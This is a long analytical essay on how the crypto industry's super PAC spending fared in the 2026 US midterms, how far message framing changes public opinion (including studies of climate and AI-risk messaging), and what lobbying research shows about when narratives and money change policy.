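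A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit put Fairshake's total spending for the cycle at $166 million, but another, *US midterms* in The Straits Times, attributes the same sum to the whole industry. White counts $170.5 million from all cryptocurrency super PACs in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), and in a later analysis she puts Fairshake's share at $154.5 million. The table shows the industry's spending in some of the main contests, based on figures from White and from Grigera Naón's *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (2026).

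| Contest | Cryptocurrency money | Did the industry's side win? |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Senate | $64 million for Jon Husted and against Sherrod Brown | No |
| Nebraska, Senate | $13.5 million against Dan Osborn | Yes |
| Illinois, Democratic primary for Senate | About $10 million against Juliana Stratton | No |
| Kentucky, Republican primary for Senate | Nearly $8 million for Andy Barr | Yes |
| Wisconsin's 1st District, House | $1.9 million for Bryan Steil and against Mitchell Berman | No |
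| Texas, Senate | $1.4 million for Ken Paxton and against James Talarico | No |

Steil's defeat was especially awkward because he chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets. The industry did better in primaries. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that $30.8 million of the $48.5 million the industry spent on competitive primaries and runoffs went to the winning side. Primary candidates usually have less money of their own, so a few hundred thousand dollars of advertising can make more difference in a primary than in a general election.

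### Why a win rate says little

Fairshake's spokesman told an industry newsletter that its side had won 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. That sounds like proof of influence, but a group can achieve a similar rate without changing a single vote. Suppose it backs 100 candidates, of whom 80 have a 95 percent chance of winning and 20 have an even chance. If its money has no effect at all, it should expect these results:

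- Favourites: 80 × 0.95 = 76 wins
- Even contests: 20 × 0.50 = 10 wins
- Total: 86 wins out of 100

This is a selection problem, because the group chose candidates who were likely to win anyway. White's figures for 2026 show the same pattern. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, or 56 percent. (Her count of 84 wins in 92 races differs slightly from the spokesman's.) A group can cheaply raise its number of wins by spending small sums on favourites. Cryptocurrency super PACs spent about $150,000 on each of 26 seats.

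Fairshake's 2024 record had the same weakness. The group claimed to have won 91 percent of its races, but Bloomberg counted only the races where Fairshake had spent at least $100,000 and found 52 wins in 61, or 85 percent. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, also favored likely winners in its endorsements. Forecasters gave 27 of its 39 candidates at least a 90 percent chance of winning.

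White also reports that about half of Fairshake's money in 2026 backed candidates who lost. That is a useful correction to the 92 percent figure, but it doesn't show that the money failed to influence voters. Nearly three-quarters of the industry's spending helped Republicans, in a year when voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran and Democrats won both houses of Congress. The main Republican super PAC for Senate races spent more than $558 million and lost all five of its most expensive contests. Some Democrats won with almost no money. The Connector's *The Democrats Who Weren't Supposed to Win* describes Lakesha Womack, who had spent $55,000 by mid-October and won a North Carolina district that Trump had carried by 14 points. With a swing that large, the industry's candidates could have lost even if its advertisements had helped them.

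Brown's two campaigns look like a natural comparison, since the industry spent heavily against the same man twice. CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026) gives his share of the vote:

| | Money against Brown | Brown | Republican | Brown's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $40 million | 46.4% | 50.2% | −3.8 points |
| 2026 (97% counted) | $64 million | 49.7% | 45.5% | +4.2 points |

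Brown gained 8 points while the spending against him rose by more than half. This doesn't show that the advertisements helped him, because his opponent was different and Trump was no longer on the ballot. A better test would compare his gain with the average change in margin over the same two years for Democrats in similar states where the industry spent nothing. If they gained 12 points, the extra money might have reduced Brown's gain by four, whereas a gain of 8 would mean it probably had little effect. The comparison would measure only the effect of the additional spending, since he faced a large campaign both times.

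Across races, researchers could record each candidate's expected margin before Fairshake announced its spending, then compare the results with those of similar candidates it ignored. The comparison would be imperfect because Fairshake may have information that forecasters lack.

None of this would measure the threat directly, because the money is supposed to influence politicians as well as voters. A more direct test would examine whether legislators changed their votes on cryptocurrency bills after Porter's defeat, and whether those who feared a primary challenge changed more than those with safe seats. Win rates would also miss any legislator who gave way before Fairshake spent money against him.

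### After the Ohio defeat

Brown himself may have been influenced. During the 2026 campaign he told the *New York Times* that cryptocurrency "has a part, a role, in our economy", a milder view than he had usually expressed as committee chairman. But he might have said so to win over moderate voters, and he still promised to take on what he called the "crypto/data center crowd".

To work, a threat must also make clear who will be punished. According to IBTimes UK's *'They're F**ked'*, Gallego asked why Fairshake had attacked Brown but not Susan Collins, a Maine Republican who had voted against the Clarity Act. Brown was not in the Senate when the bill failed. If the industry attacks Democratic critics but spares Republicans who vote against it, Democrats have less reason to think that cooperation will protect them. In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily supporting candidates of both parties in general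 elections. In 2026 the industry's super PACs spent at most about $1 million supporting any one Democrat in a general election.

Fairshake has said it will return in 2028, when the political map will be different. It still has allies in both parties. Stand With Crypto counts 226 members of the new House as friendly, based on its own ratings. The group gave an A to Talarico, the Texas Democrat whom other cryptocurrency groups spent money to defeat.

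The Clarity Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Asked what Congress could achieve before then, Moreno answered, "Zero. Zero." Meanwhile, the SEC and CFTC are writing their own rules. National Law Review's *Senate Fails to Advance CLARITY Act* (2026) describes one of them, a proposed SEC regime for digital securities offerings. Moreno thinks the agencies can accomplish 80 percent of what the industry needs. The Block's *Hill, Moreno blame delays for missed Clarity Act window* (2026) reports that French Hill, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, is less confident because companies and critics can challenge agency rules in court. A later administration could also try to rewrite the rules.

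Some Democrats want to try again to pass the Clarity Act. The Block's *Democrats Horsford and Gottheimer see a path to reviving the Clarity Act* (2026) reports that Representatives Steven Horsford and Josh Gottheimer expect a bipartisan deal to be possible in 2027 if it includes stronger ethics provisions. Cryptocurrency super PACs had spent about $1 million to help Horsford, who was already likely to win. A new bill would probably have to go through the Senate Banking Committee, which Warren is expected to chair.

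## How far framing changes public opinion

Fairshake could pressure Congress without changing any voter's mind about cryptocurrency. Most of the other campaigns described so far tried to change people's minds about the technology, and their sponsors assumed that the right message would succeed. Political scientists have tested that assumption in hundreds of experiments.

### Beliefs, weights and salience

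A message can change what people believe, which of their beliefs they weigh most heavily, or how much they care about the issue. The first two are easier to tell apart with a formula that psychologists often use for attitudes:

attitude = (w₁ × v₁) + (w₂ × v₂) + …

Each v is how good or bad a person thinks something is in one respect. Each w is the weight the person gives to that respect, and the weights add up to 1. For example, a Millbrook resident might score delivery drones +4 for convenience and −3 for noise, and at first give the two equal weight.

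| | Convenience | Noise | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.5 × 4 | 0.5 × −3 | +0.5 |
| After a test finds the drones quieter than expected | 0.5 × 4 | 0.5 × −1 | +1.5 |
| Or after a week of news about noise | 0.3 × 4 | 0.7 × −3 | −0.9 |

The test changed a belief, whereas the week of news turned the resident against the drones by changing only how much weight they gave to what they already believed. Researchers call this change in weight a framing effect. Real messages usually change both beliefs and weights, because a story about noise also contains facts. Leeper and Slothuus argued in a 2015 working paper that the information in a message affects opinion more than its emphasis does.

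The formula does not include salience. Of two residents who both score −0.9, one may go to the council meeting while the other soon forgets the subject. A poll that only measures support for or opposition to drones will miss that difference.

### The standard experiment

In a typical framing experiment, researchers randomly give people different versions of a message and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference in the answers must come from the messages.

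Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) describe a survey question about whether to let a hate group hold a rally. When interviewers began the question with "Given the importance of free speech", 85 percent of people said yes, compared with 45 percent when they began it with "Given the risk of violence".

Researchers need a control group that reads nothing or something neutral to tell whether a frame works better than no message, because comparing two frames shows only how they perform against each other. In the survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), for example, AI experts received either one of three warnings about advanced technology or, as a baseline, a magazine article about AI that left out existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster).

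Framing rarely produces gaps of 40 points. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. A medium effect is conventionally about half a standard deviation, which would mean that roughly 69 percent of people who saw the message scored above the average person who did not. But the effects were small in more realistic studies where people saw competing frames, and effects on behaviour were negligible.

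Effects are even smaller in tests of real advertisements. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people. The average advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by an estimated 0.7 percentage points. Part of the gap exists because Americans already had firm views of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, while academics often choose subjects that participants have barely thought about. Journals also prefer to publish experiments that find an effect, which inflates the average of published results.

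Averages can hide useful differences between messages. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested their own advertisements in 2018 and 2020. Some advertisements worked noticeably better than others, but common theories of persuasion predicted poorly which ones would. A campaign that can afford to test its messages therefore has an advantage over one that relies on a consultant's instincts.

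### Competition, decay and party loyalty

When Sniderman and Theriault let some people hear both sides, those people mostly relied on the values they already held, and much of the framing effect disappeared. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) examined this more closely in "Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies", using a proposal to limit urban growth and a planned rally by a hate group. They first had people rate how convincing various arguments were, then showed participants different combinations. Two strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled out, leaving average opinion close to the control group's. Repeating a weak frame had little effect, and setting a weak frame against a strong one could even push people towards the strong one.

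In these experiments, the quality of an argument mattered more than how often people read it, which fits poorly with the common belief that the side with more money wins by repeating itself. But every participant read what the researchers handed out, whereas outside the laboratory a poorly funded group may have a strong argument that hardly anyone hears.

Effects also fade. In 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomise the timing and volume of about $2 million of broadcast advertising across different parts of the state. The researchers interviewed around 1,000 voters a day and found that the television advertisements clearly raised support for Perry, but that most of the gain disappeared within a week or two. Chong and Druckman (2010) found that when people received opposing messages weeks apart, many sided with the more recent one, unless the first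 had led them to form a firm opinion.

Party loyalty also limits framing. Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus (2013) gave people strong and weak arguments about oil drilling and immigration. Participants followed the stronger argument when they read that the parties were not far apart. When they read that the parties were sharply divided, they followed their own party, even if it had the weaker argument, and felt more confident in their opinion. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar pattern from a survey experiment run during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Both frames and party cues strengthened voters' existing partisan attachments, whichever side the message supported.

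### Recasting climate policy

Climate change is a hard test for framing because most people have already heard the arguments and know which party makes them. Campaigners have still hoped that talking about health, security or jobs would win over people unmoved by climate warnings. The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet wrote that reframing, repeated through trusted media and opinion leaders, "can generate the level of public engagement required for policy action" (quoted in McCright et al., 2016).

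*Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two experiments with just under 1,700 Americans. Participants read a text that justified cutting emissions as a way to reduce climate risks, bring innovation and jobs, build stronger communities or protect health. The researchers then measured support for government policy, willingness to change personal behaviour and willingness to act as an environmental citizen.

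The alternative justifications made no statistically significant difference to any of these measures. They also did not help among people who doubted that climate change was serious. The larger estimates for that group showed less support for climate policy after an alternative frame, though these could have been due to chance. Many of the doubters still supported government action on emissions, so a campaign may not need to change someone's view of the problem to win their support for a policy.

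Bernauer and McGrath attribute the result to what participants already knew. Someone who has heard about green jobs for years has in effect already received the treatment, so one more paragraph adds little. They expect framing to work better on people who know little about a subject or have mixed feelings about it.

The study advised politicians to keep climate risk as the main justification for climate policy, because money and public attention are limited. This advice goes slightly beyond the data. If the alternatives did about as well as the climate-risk text, a politician in a coal state could talk about jobs instead without losing support. The comparison also doesn't show whether any of the texts would have won more support than no text at all.

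Other studies' findings differ partly because they measured different things. Climate Home News contrasted the result with a 2012 paper by Teresa Myers and colleagues, in which a public health frame made people feel hopeful, but people can feel hopeful without supporting a carbon tax. The paper also found that a national security frame could anger people who already dismissed climate change.

McCright and colleagues tested four positive frames for climate change: economic opportunity, national security, Christian stewardship and public health. Unlike most earlier tests, theirs also showed some participants a competing message that denied climate change. The positive frames had little or no effect on people's beliefs. The denial message reduced belief in climate change and support for cutting emissions, especially among conservatives. This difference would help campaigns to block a law, because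 they need only create doubt. The denial message may also have had more effect because participants had heard it less often than the positive arguments.

The largest later test, by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), also found small effects. They tried 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policy the most, by 2.6 percent. Frightening messages increased willingness to share climate information by 12.1 percent, but none of the interventions made people do more of a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several made them do less. An organisation that judges its warnings by how often people share them could easily overestimate their effect.

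Sustained advertising has shifted opinion somewhat more. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied a month-long online campaign in two competitive congressional districts. Its videos showed speakers likely to appeal to conservatives, including a retired general and a former Republican congressman, talking about climate change. Republicans' understanding that climate change is happening, human-caused and harmful rose by several percentage points. Because the campaign combined repetition with unusual messengers, it is unclear how much of the effect came from what the speakers said and how much from who they were.

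### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

AI companies, researchers and campaigners have warned since 2023 that advanced AI could kill everyone. Some critics object that these warnings distract from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and false information. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which disagrees with these critics, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today."

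*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some saw headlines about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others saw headlines about AI's benefits. Participants then reported how worried they were about different dangers.

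The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Across the experiments, people remained more concerned about present harms than about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay sympathetic to existential-risk concerns, quotes a post in which Hoes described the result as people putting current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". That wording does not suggest that Hoes set out to defend warnings of extinction, which makes the finding a little more convincing.

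The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction hypothesis, in which a person's fear of one danger crowds out their fear of another. University of Zurich researchers Hoes and Gilardi worded their conclusion more carefully than their title. Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

People can worry about two dangers at once, but legislative committees have limited hearing days and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, and concludes that the effects on funding and regulators' attention remain an open question. A better test of these effects would compare how committees, newspapers and funders divided their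 time and money before and after warnings of extinction became common.

Even a change in those budgets would not show who caused it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT could have increased both investment in AI and fear of it, which it finds a simpler explanation than the claim that talk of extinction drove investment and hype. It also points out that more investment in AI does not necessarily mean less attention to present harms. It accepts that warnings could distract from those harms if they are very abstract, concern only systems that do not exist, and explicitly play down current problems.

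### Jobs, children and the race with China

People who want AI rules have also argued among themselves about which warnings to use. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages on 20 and 21 October 2025. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise public concern about AI. Their co-authors came from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four therefore wanted messages that build support for AI rules, but their finding went against a message that many on their side prefer.

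There were three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. A message scores above zero if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, while those about existential risk did worst. The messages about children did about equally well however they were worded. Messages about weapons did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest participants.

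Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is ineffective for engaging the public, but their ranking of six themes cannot show that. Participants had to choose between messages, so some theme had to come last even if all six would make people more likely to sign a petition. The study had no control group and did not measure whether anyone signed a petition or called Congress. Participants predicted what would move them, and such predictions are not always accurate.

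The wording of single messages also strongly affected the results. One of the three mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from about zero. With only three messages on extinction, it is hard to know how much people were rejecting the subject and how much they disliked those sentences. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth of six themes, although the paper's abstract calls it the worst "across all demographics".

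Concern about jobs, the winning theme, puts little pressure on legislators when people see job loss as a private problem. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Children may be the better theme for a campaign, since parents who blame a company for harming a child are more likely to want a law.

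Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons why warnings of extinction might fail. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. These reasons are plausible, but the ranking did not test them. The researchers acknowledge a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed Americans dying in a nuclear war and is widely credited with affecting opinion and policy. They respond that viewers in 1983 had real memories of bombed cities, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

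The test did not include a common argument against regulation, that AI rules would let China get ahead. Chong and Druckman's results suggest that a strong opposing argument could cancel much of the advantage of even the best safety message. Gallup came closer to posing this trade-off in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. Eighty percent of Americans favoured keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if development became slower. But slower development is a much milder consequence than falling behind China, so an experiment that randomly varied the wording between the two would be a fairer test.

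### From the laboratory to an election

A message's effect in an experiment is only the starting point for estimating its political effect. One also has to know how many people will see it and how much of the effect will last until they vote. Two invented campaigns show how much this can matter:

| | Striking video | Dull advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on people who see it | 10 points | 2 points |
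| Share of voters who see it | 5% | 60% |
| Share of the effect left on election day | 20% | 80%, because it keeps running |
| Effect on the whole electorate | 0.1 points | about 1 point |

The dull advertisement does nearly ten times as well, even though its effect in the laboratory was only a fifth as large. The calculation rests on assumptions that favor both campaigns. It leaves out the other side's reply and assumes that voters who see a message respond as experimental participants do. People who choose to watch a video about AI risk may already agree with it.

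A one-point effect is too small to matter in most elections but enough to decide a few. Sherrod Brown would have kept his Senate seat in 2024 if about 2 percent of voters had switched to him. A campaign can also get more from a small effect by choosing its audience. Seismic sorted people in five countries into 20 groups and looked for those who were both worried about some aspect of AI and unusually likely to take civic action. Getting a few thousand such people to call their representatives may achieve more than shifting the average opinion of people who will never mention AI to a politician.

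A large change in opinion may achieve nothing if people do not care much about the issue. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 percent of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet when Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Persuading another 10 percent to worry about AI would give politicians little reason to act if those people also ranked it below other problems.

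News events can change that ranking faster than messages can. American searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several prominent warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. Like the most effective critical stories about nuclear power, these reports had identifiable victims and a company to blame. However, searches measure curiosity, which can pass quickly.

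Party leaders can undo much of the effect of framing. When Republican leaders attacked the Green New Deal, their voters' support for it fell far more than any of the climate messages had moved people the other way. Many people still know little about AI policy, so by Bernauer and McGrath's reasoning they should be easier to persuade than people who have argued about climate change for decades. Their lack of firm opinions also makes it easier for the next message to change their minds again. If the parties take clearly opposite sides on AI, the experiments by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus suggest that many voters will follow their party even when the other side has the better argument.

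## When a narrative changes policy

A narrative affects policy when someone with authority makes a different decision because of it. That person may be a committee chair who ignores polls, so changing voters' minds is only one way to change a law, and often not the most direct.

### How a story can reach a decision

Many proposals fail because officials never take them up. A story that makes a problem look urgent can therefore matter even if it persuades nobody to support a particular solution. It can also give another institution a say, as when opponents of nuclear power recast the warm water from a reactor as an environmental problem that courts could review.

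A narrative can also change policy by connecting a problem to an existing proposal. John Kingdon's "multiple streams" theory, which helped to explain California's electric car mandate, describes three largely independent processes. Officials come to see certain conditions as problems, often after a crisis or a new statistic. Specialists work on proposals, whether or not anybody currently wants them. Elections and shifts in the national mood change what politicians are willing to consider. Occasionally the three align and open what Kingdon calls a policy window. People who have been promoting a proposal for years then try to present it as the answer to the current problem.

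Advocates can tie a policy request to a current event even when the connection is thin. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) describes how a trade group for makers of road signs asked for more federal money after the attacks of 11 September 2001, arguing that better signs would prevent traffic jams after a terrorist attack. Patience often matters more than ingenuity. Groups representing audiologists and deaf people argued for a decade that testing infants' hearing was better than waiting until they started school, before Congress paid for 22 small grants to states in 1999.

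A story can also give officials a public reason for their decision. American banks have long tried to limit the growth of credit unions, which are non-profit lenders owned by their members. A bank lobbyist complained that people associate credit unions with the small-town savings society in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, and that "no one wants to tax mom and pop." A legislator who sides with the credit unions therefore has an explanation that voters will accept. The banks did better in court, where that image presumably mattered less. It is hard to tell whether such a story changed a legislator's decision or only made it easier to defend.

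Finally, a campaign can make a vote riskier for a legislator's reelection, as Fairshake tried to do. Campaigns that ask the public to contact Congress carry a similar message, but they can backfire. If few people respond, officials may conclude that voters don't share the lobbyists' concern.

### What happened to 98 issues

Famous lobbying victories cannot show how often lobbying works, because people remember them for succeeding. For a fairer sample, Baumgartner and four colleagues picked organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a greater chance of selection. They then asked a lobbyist at each one to name the federal issue he or she had worked on most recently, however obscure. The answers ranged from trade with China to the difference between a "boat" and a "ship" in a law on injured workers.

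This produced 98 issues. The researchers interviewed 315 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years:

| Change in policy | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 issues | 58 issues |
| Modest | 13 | 13 |
| Significant | 17 | 27 |

Most attempts to change policy failed, even though lobbyists had presumably avoided the ones they considered hopeless. Blocking a change is easier than enacting one, which political scientists call the status quo advantage. A bill has to get through committees and both houses of Congress, and opponents need to stop it only once. They can also win by raising doubts about cost or unintended effects, while supporters have to show that an untried policy will work. On 22 of the issues, people who wanted change were divided between competing proposals, whereas defenders of existing policy almost always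 formed a single side.

When policy did change, it usually changed a lot. This fits the pattern of long stability and sudden upheaval that Baumgartner and Jones had found in nuclear power. The size of the changes also explains why companies spend money fighting proposals that will probably fail. One rule in the sample cut the permitted sulphur content of petrol by 90 percent, and observers expected it to bankrupt many small refineries.

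Campaigners very rarely changed what an issue was about. Baumgartner and colleagues compared the terms of each debate at the first interviews with those in the next Congress and found a new frame on only four of the 98 issues. On three of them, the new frame joined the existing ones:

- The Bush administration added local control to a dispute over roads in national forests.
- Republican senators turned a bankruptcy bill partly into a dispute about protests at abortion clinics.
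- Shops with physical premises recast the tax treatment of online sales as a matter of fairness between businesses.

On the fourth issue, a federal tax on telephone bills, a weakening economy made the government's need for revenue the main consideration. An outside interest group therefore supplied the new frame in only one of the four cases, online sales. Policy changed on 40 issues, nearly always without reframing.

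A lobbyist who tries to redefine an issue faces opponents who know the subject equally well and will point out whatever the new version omits. Allies may have joined because of the old argument. A congressional aide who has persuaded a legislator to use one argument will not welcome a different one a few months later.

These results apply less well to new technologies, because most of the issues already had a history and the study was not designed to examine how people first defined them. The study's four years were also a short period for this kind of change. Nuclear power's image took more than a decade to change, and the argument that American courts were sentencing innocent people to death gained influence over many years. The study is strong evidence against the idea that a clever slogan can quickly redefine an established dispute, but it provides little evidence about what happens while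 most officials are still deciding how to define a technology.

### What lobbyists say in private

The same researchers asked lobbyists and other advocates for the main arguments they used to persuade people. They classified the answers from 172 sides, meaning groups of people who wanted the same outcome on an issue. A side could use several arguments:

| Argument | Share of sides | Example |
|---|---|---|
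| Whether a policy is feasible | 72.1% | Regulators lack the data to set sound limits on pesticides |
| A widely shared goal | 62.8% | Old people should not have to choose between medicine and food |
| Costs to companies or individuals | 53.5% | Freight railways would pass the cost of subsidising commuter trains on to customers |
| A looming crisis | About 6% | Cheap steel imports are bankrupting American producers |

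Few sides mentioned national security, even though some of the interviews took place after September 2001.

Lobbying differs from public rhetoric mainly because of its audience. An advertisement has to catch the attention of people who know little about the subject. A committee's senior lawyer already knows the subject and will probably meet the lobbyist again, so exaggeration is risky. Lobbyists also want officials to call them for advice, which is more likely if they are known for their technical knowledge. Someone who studied only the advertisements about electric cars would conclude that the dispute was about banning petrol cars and miss years of technical argument about batteries.

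The interviews are less reliable on money and elections. Lobbyists almost never said that they used campaign donations as an argument, but few would admit that to a professor. Donations may also influence legislators without lobbyists mentioning them. One lobbyist complained that an ally in Congress had voted as the lobbyist wanted but refused to lead the effort because he wanted to raise money from technology companies.

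### Does the richer side win?

Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful lobbying efforts. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52 percent of the issues they could compare, and the side that gave more in campaign donations did so on 47 percent.

Money may still matter, but its effect is hard to see because rich organisations often oppose each other, and often work with poor ones that share in the same victory or defeat. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. Defenders of existing policy who had far more resources kept it in place on six issues out of seven. Challengers with a similar advantage won some change on five out of 12, about the same rate as for all 98 issues. The numbers are small, but they suggest that money is better at preventing change than at producing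 it. In a statistical model that accounted for other factors, resources helped both sides over two years, but after four years the effect was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for challengers.

The president's position mattered more. In the model, defenders of existing policy had an 88 percent chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance when it was. However, an administration may choose fights it expects to win.

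In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes from opinion polls conducted between 1981 and 2002. They compared what the government did with the preferences of average citizens, well-off citizens and powerful interest groups. They found that well-off citizens and business groups each had a substantial independent influence on policy, while average citizens and mass-membership groups had little or none.

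Critics objected that middle-income and rich Americans usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) re-examined the data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time. Omar Bashir (2015) pointed out that the model explained only a small part of the variation in outcomes, and questioned whether its method could detect the influence of average citizens at all. In a reply excerpted by Election Law Blog, Gilens and Page called some of the critiques "sensible" but stood by their central finding.

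These criticisms weaken the result for business groups less, and that result matters more here. But the study recorded which side the groups took, not how hard they lobbied or what story they told. Groups may also have supported proposals that were likely to pass anyway.

Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* tries to reconcile Gilens and Page's study with Baumgartner's. The foundation, which campaigned for open government, argues that opposing sides' resources cancel out across lobbying groups as a whole, but a small, stable elite still gets much of what it wants. The 100 businesses and trade associations that spent the most accounted for between 37 and 48 percent of all business lobbying from 1998 to 2012. By the end of that period, 91 percent of them had also been in the top 100 the year before. Gilens and Page studied the positions of groups like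 these, whereas Baumgartner's sample included many smaller ones.

One of Baumgartner's own results counts against this explanation. His team found that having members of *Fortune* magazine's "Power 25", a list of the most influential lobbying groups, did not improve a side's chances, partly because these groups opposed each other on 17 issues. A stronger explanation is that current policy already reflects decades of lobbying, so an established industry can lose half of its new fights and still keep the advantages it won long ago.

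Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of banks that earned fees on student loans while the federal government bore most of the risk. When they wrote, the banks had protected this arrangement in every Congress. In 2010 Congress abolished it, with President Obama's support. Established interests can lose, but their opponents may have to wait a long time for a sympathetic president and congressional majority.

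### Quiet politics

Business may also do best when it faces no opposition. Marie Hojnacki and three colleagues, writing for Good Authority, a political science site, report that business and citizen groups succeeded about equally often on the 98 issues when they faced opposition. When they faced none, business usually won, while officials tended to ignore citizen groups. Nobody fought the purchase of more army helicopters, and the manufacturer's side got the money. A campaign to reform criminal justice also faced no organised opposition, but it made no progress.

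Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, attributes this kind of advantage to low salience. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Many people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but voters rarely follow the rules that govern them, so political parties leave the subject alone. Managers can then shape the rules through skilled lobbying and through legislators' deference to their expertise. Culpepper considers these tools more important than campaign donations. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, describes a Dutch committee that outsiders saw as a failure but that had protected companies' defences against takeovers, which was what the managers wanted most.

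Culpepper's central claim, stated in the book's last chapter, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Once voters are paying attention, politicians have more to lose by deferring to companies. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) cites Swiss referendums on immigration and executive pay in which business was united and still lost. A study of more than 2,000 positions taken by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, found that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public was on its side (summarised in American Affairs).

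Culpepper's claim would be wrong if business won as often on noisy issues as on quiet ones, after allowing for how popular its position was initially. A single noisy victory does not refute it. In 2015, for example, Swiss voters rejected a national inheritance tax after business associations warned that it would destroy small and medium-sized companies. Culpepper could reply that the associations had to persuade voters openly, like anybody else. But if every noisy victory counts as fair persuasion, no result could contradict the theory, so researchers need to measure salience and public opinion before the campaign starts.

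Hojnacki and colleagues report a pattern that fits the theory badly. Under George W. Bush, business won several prominent fights, including the repeal of workplace injury rules and the estate tax. The press covered these fights more heavily than the issues citizen groups had won, such as limits on chlorine by-products in drinking water. Having a friendly president may have mattered more than salience in those cases, and a handful of issues is too few to test the theory properly.

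Campaigns also try to change an issue's salience. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to a collection of articles on Culpepper's idea, argues that no policy area is inherently quiet or noisy. An issue may be quiet because voters find it dull, or because companies have confined it to technical committees. In the second case, low salience is partly a result of business power as well as a source of it, so a correlation alone cannot show which came first.

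### When a campaign deserves the credit

Anyone who claims that a campaign changed a decision should be able to provide four kinds of evidence:

- **Timing.** The campaign began before officials had made up their minds, which may be long before they voted.
- **A plausible route.** Officials met the campaigners, used their argument or wording, or had reason to fear the electoral consequences of ignoring them.
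- **A comparison.** Officials decided differently in a similar place, or at a similar time, where there was no such campaign.
- **Rival causes.** The decision is hard to explain by an election, a change in the economy, a court ruling or something else that happened at the same time.

The campaign against the 3 percent federal tax on telephone bills shows why timing and a link to lawmakers are not enough to establish that a campaign changed policy. In 1999 telephone companies set up and paid for a coalition of nearly 100 groups, including organisations of Mexican Americans, who had unusually high long-distance bills. They hired a former White House lawyer and found a junior member of the House of Representatives to lead the effort. In May 2000 the House voted to abolish the tax, with only two members against. The vote followed the campaign, and the campaign had a recruited member working for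 it in the House, so both kinds of evidence pointed to its influence.

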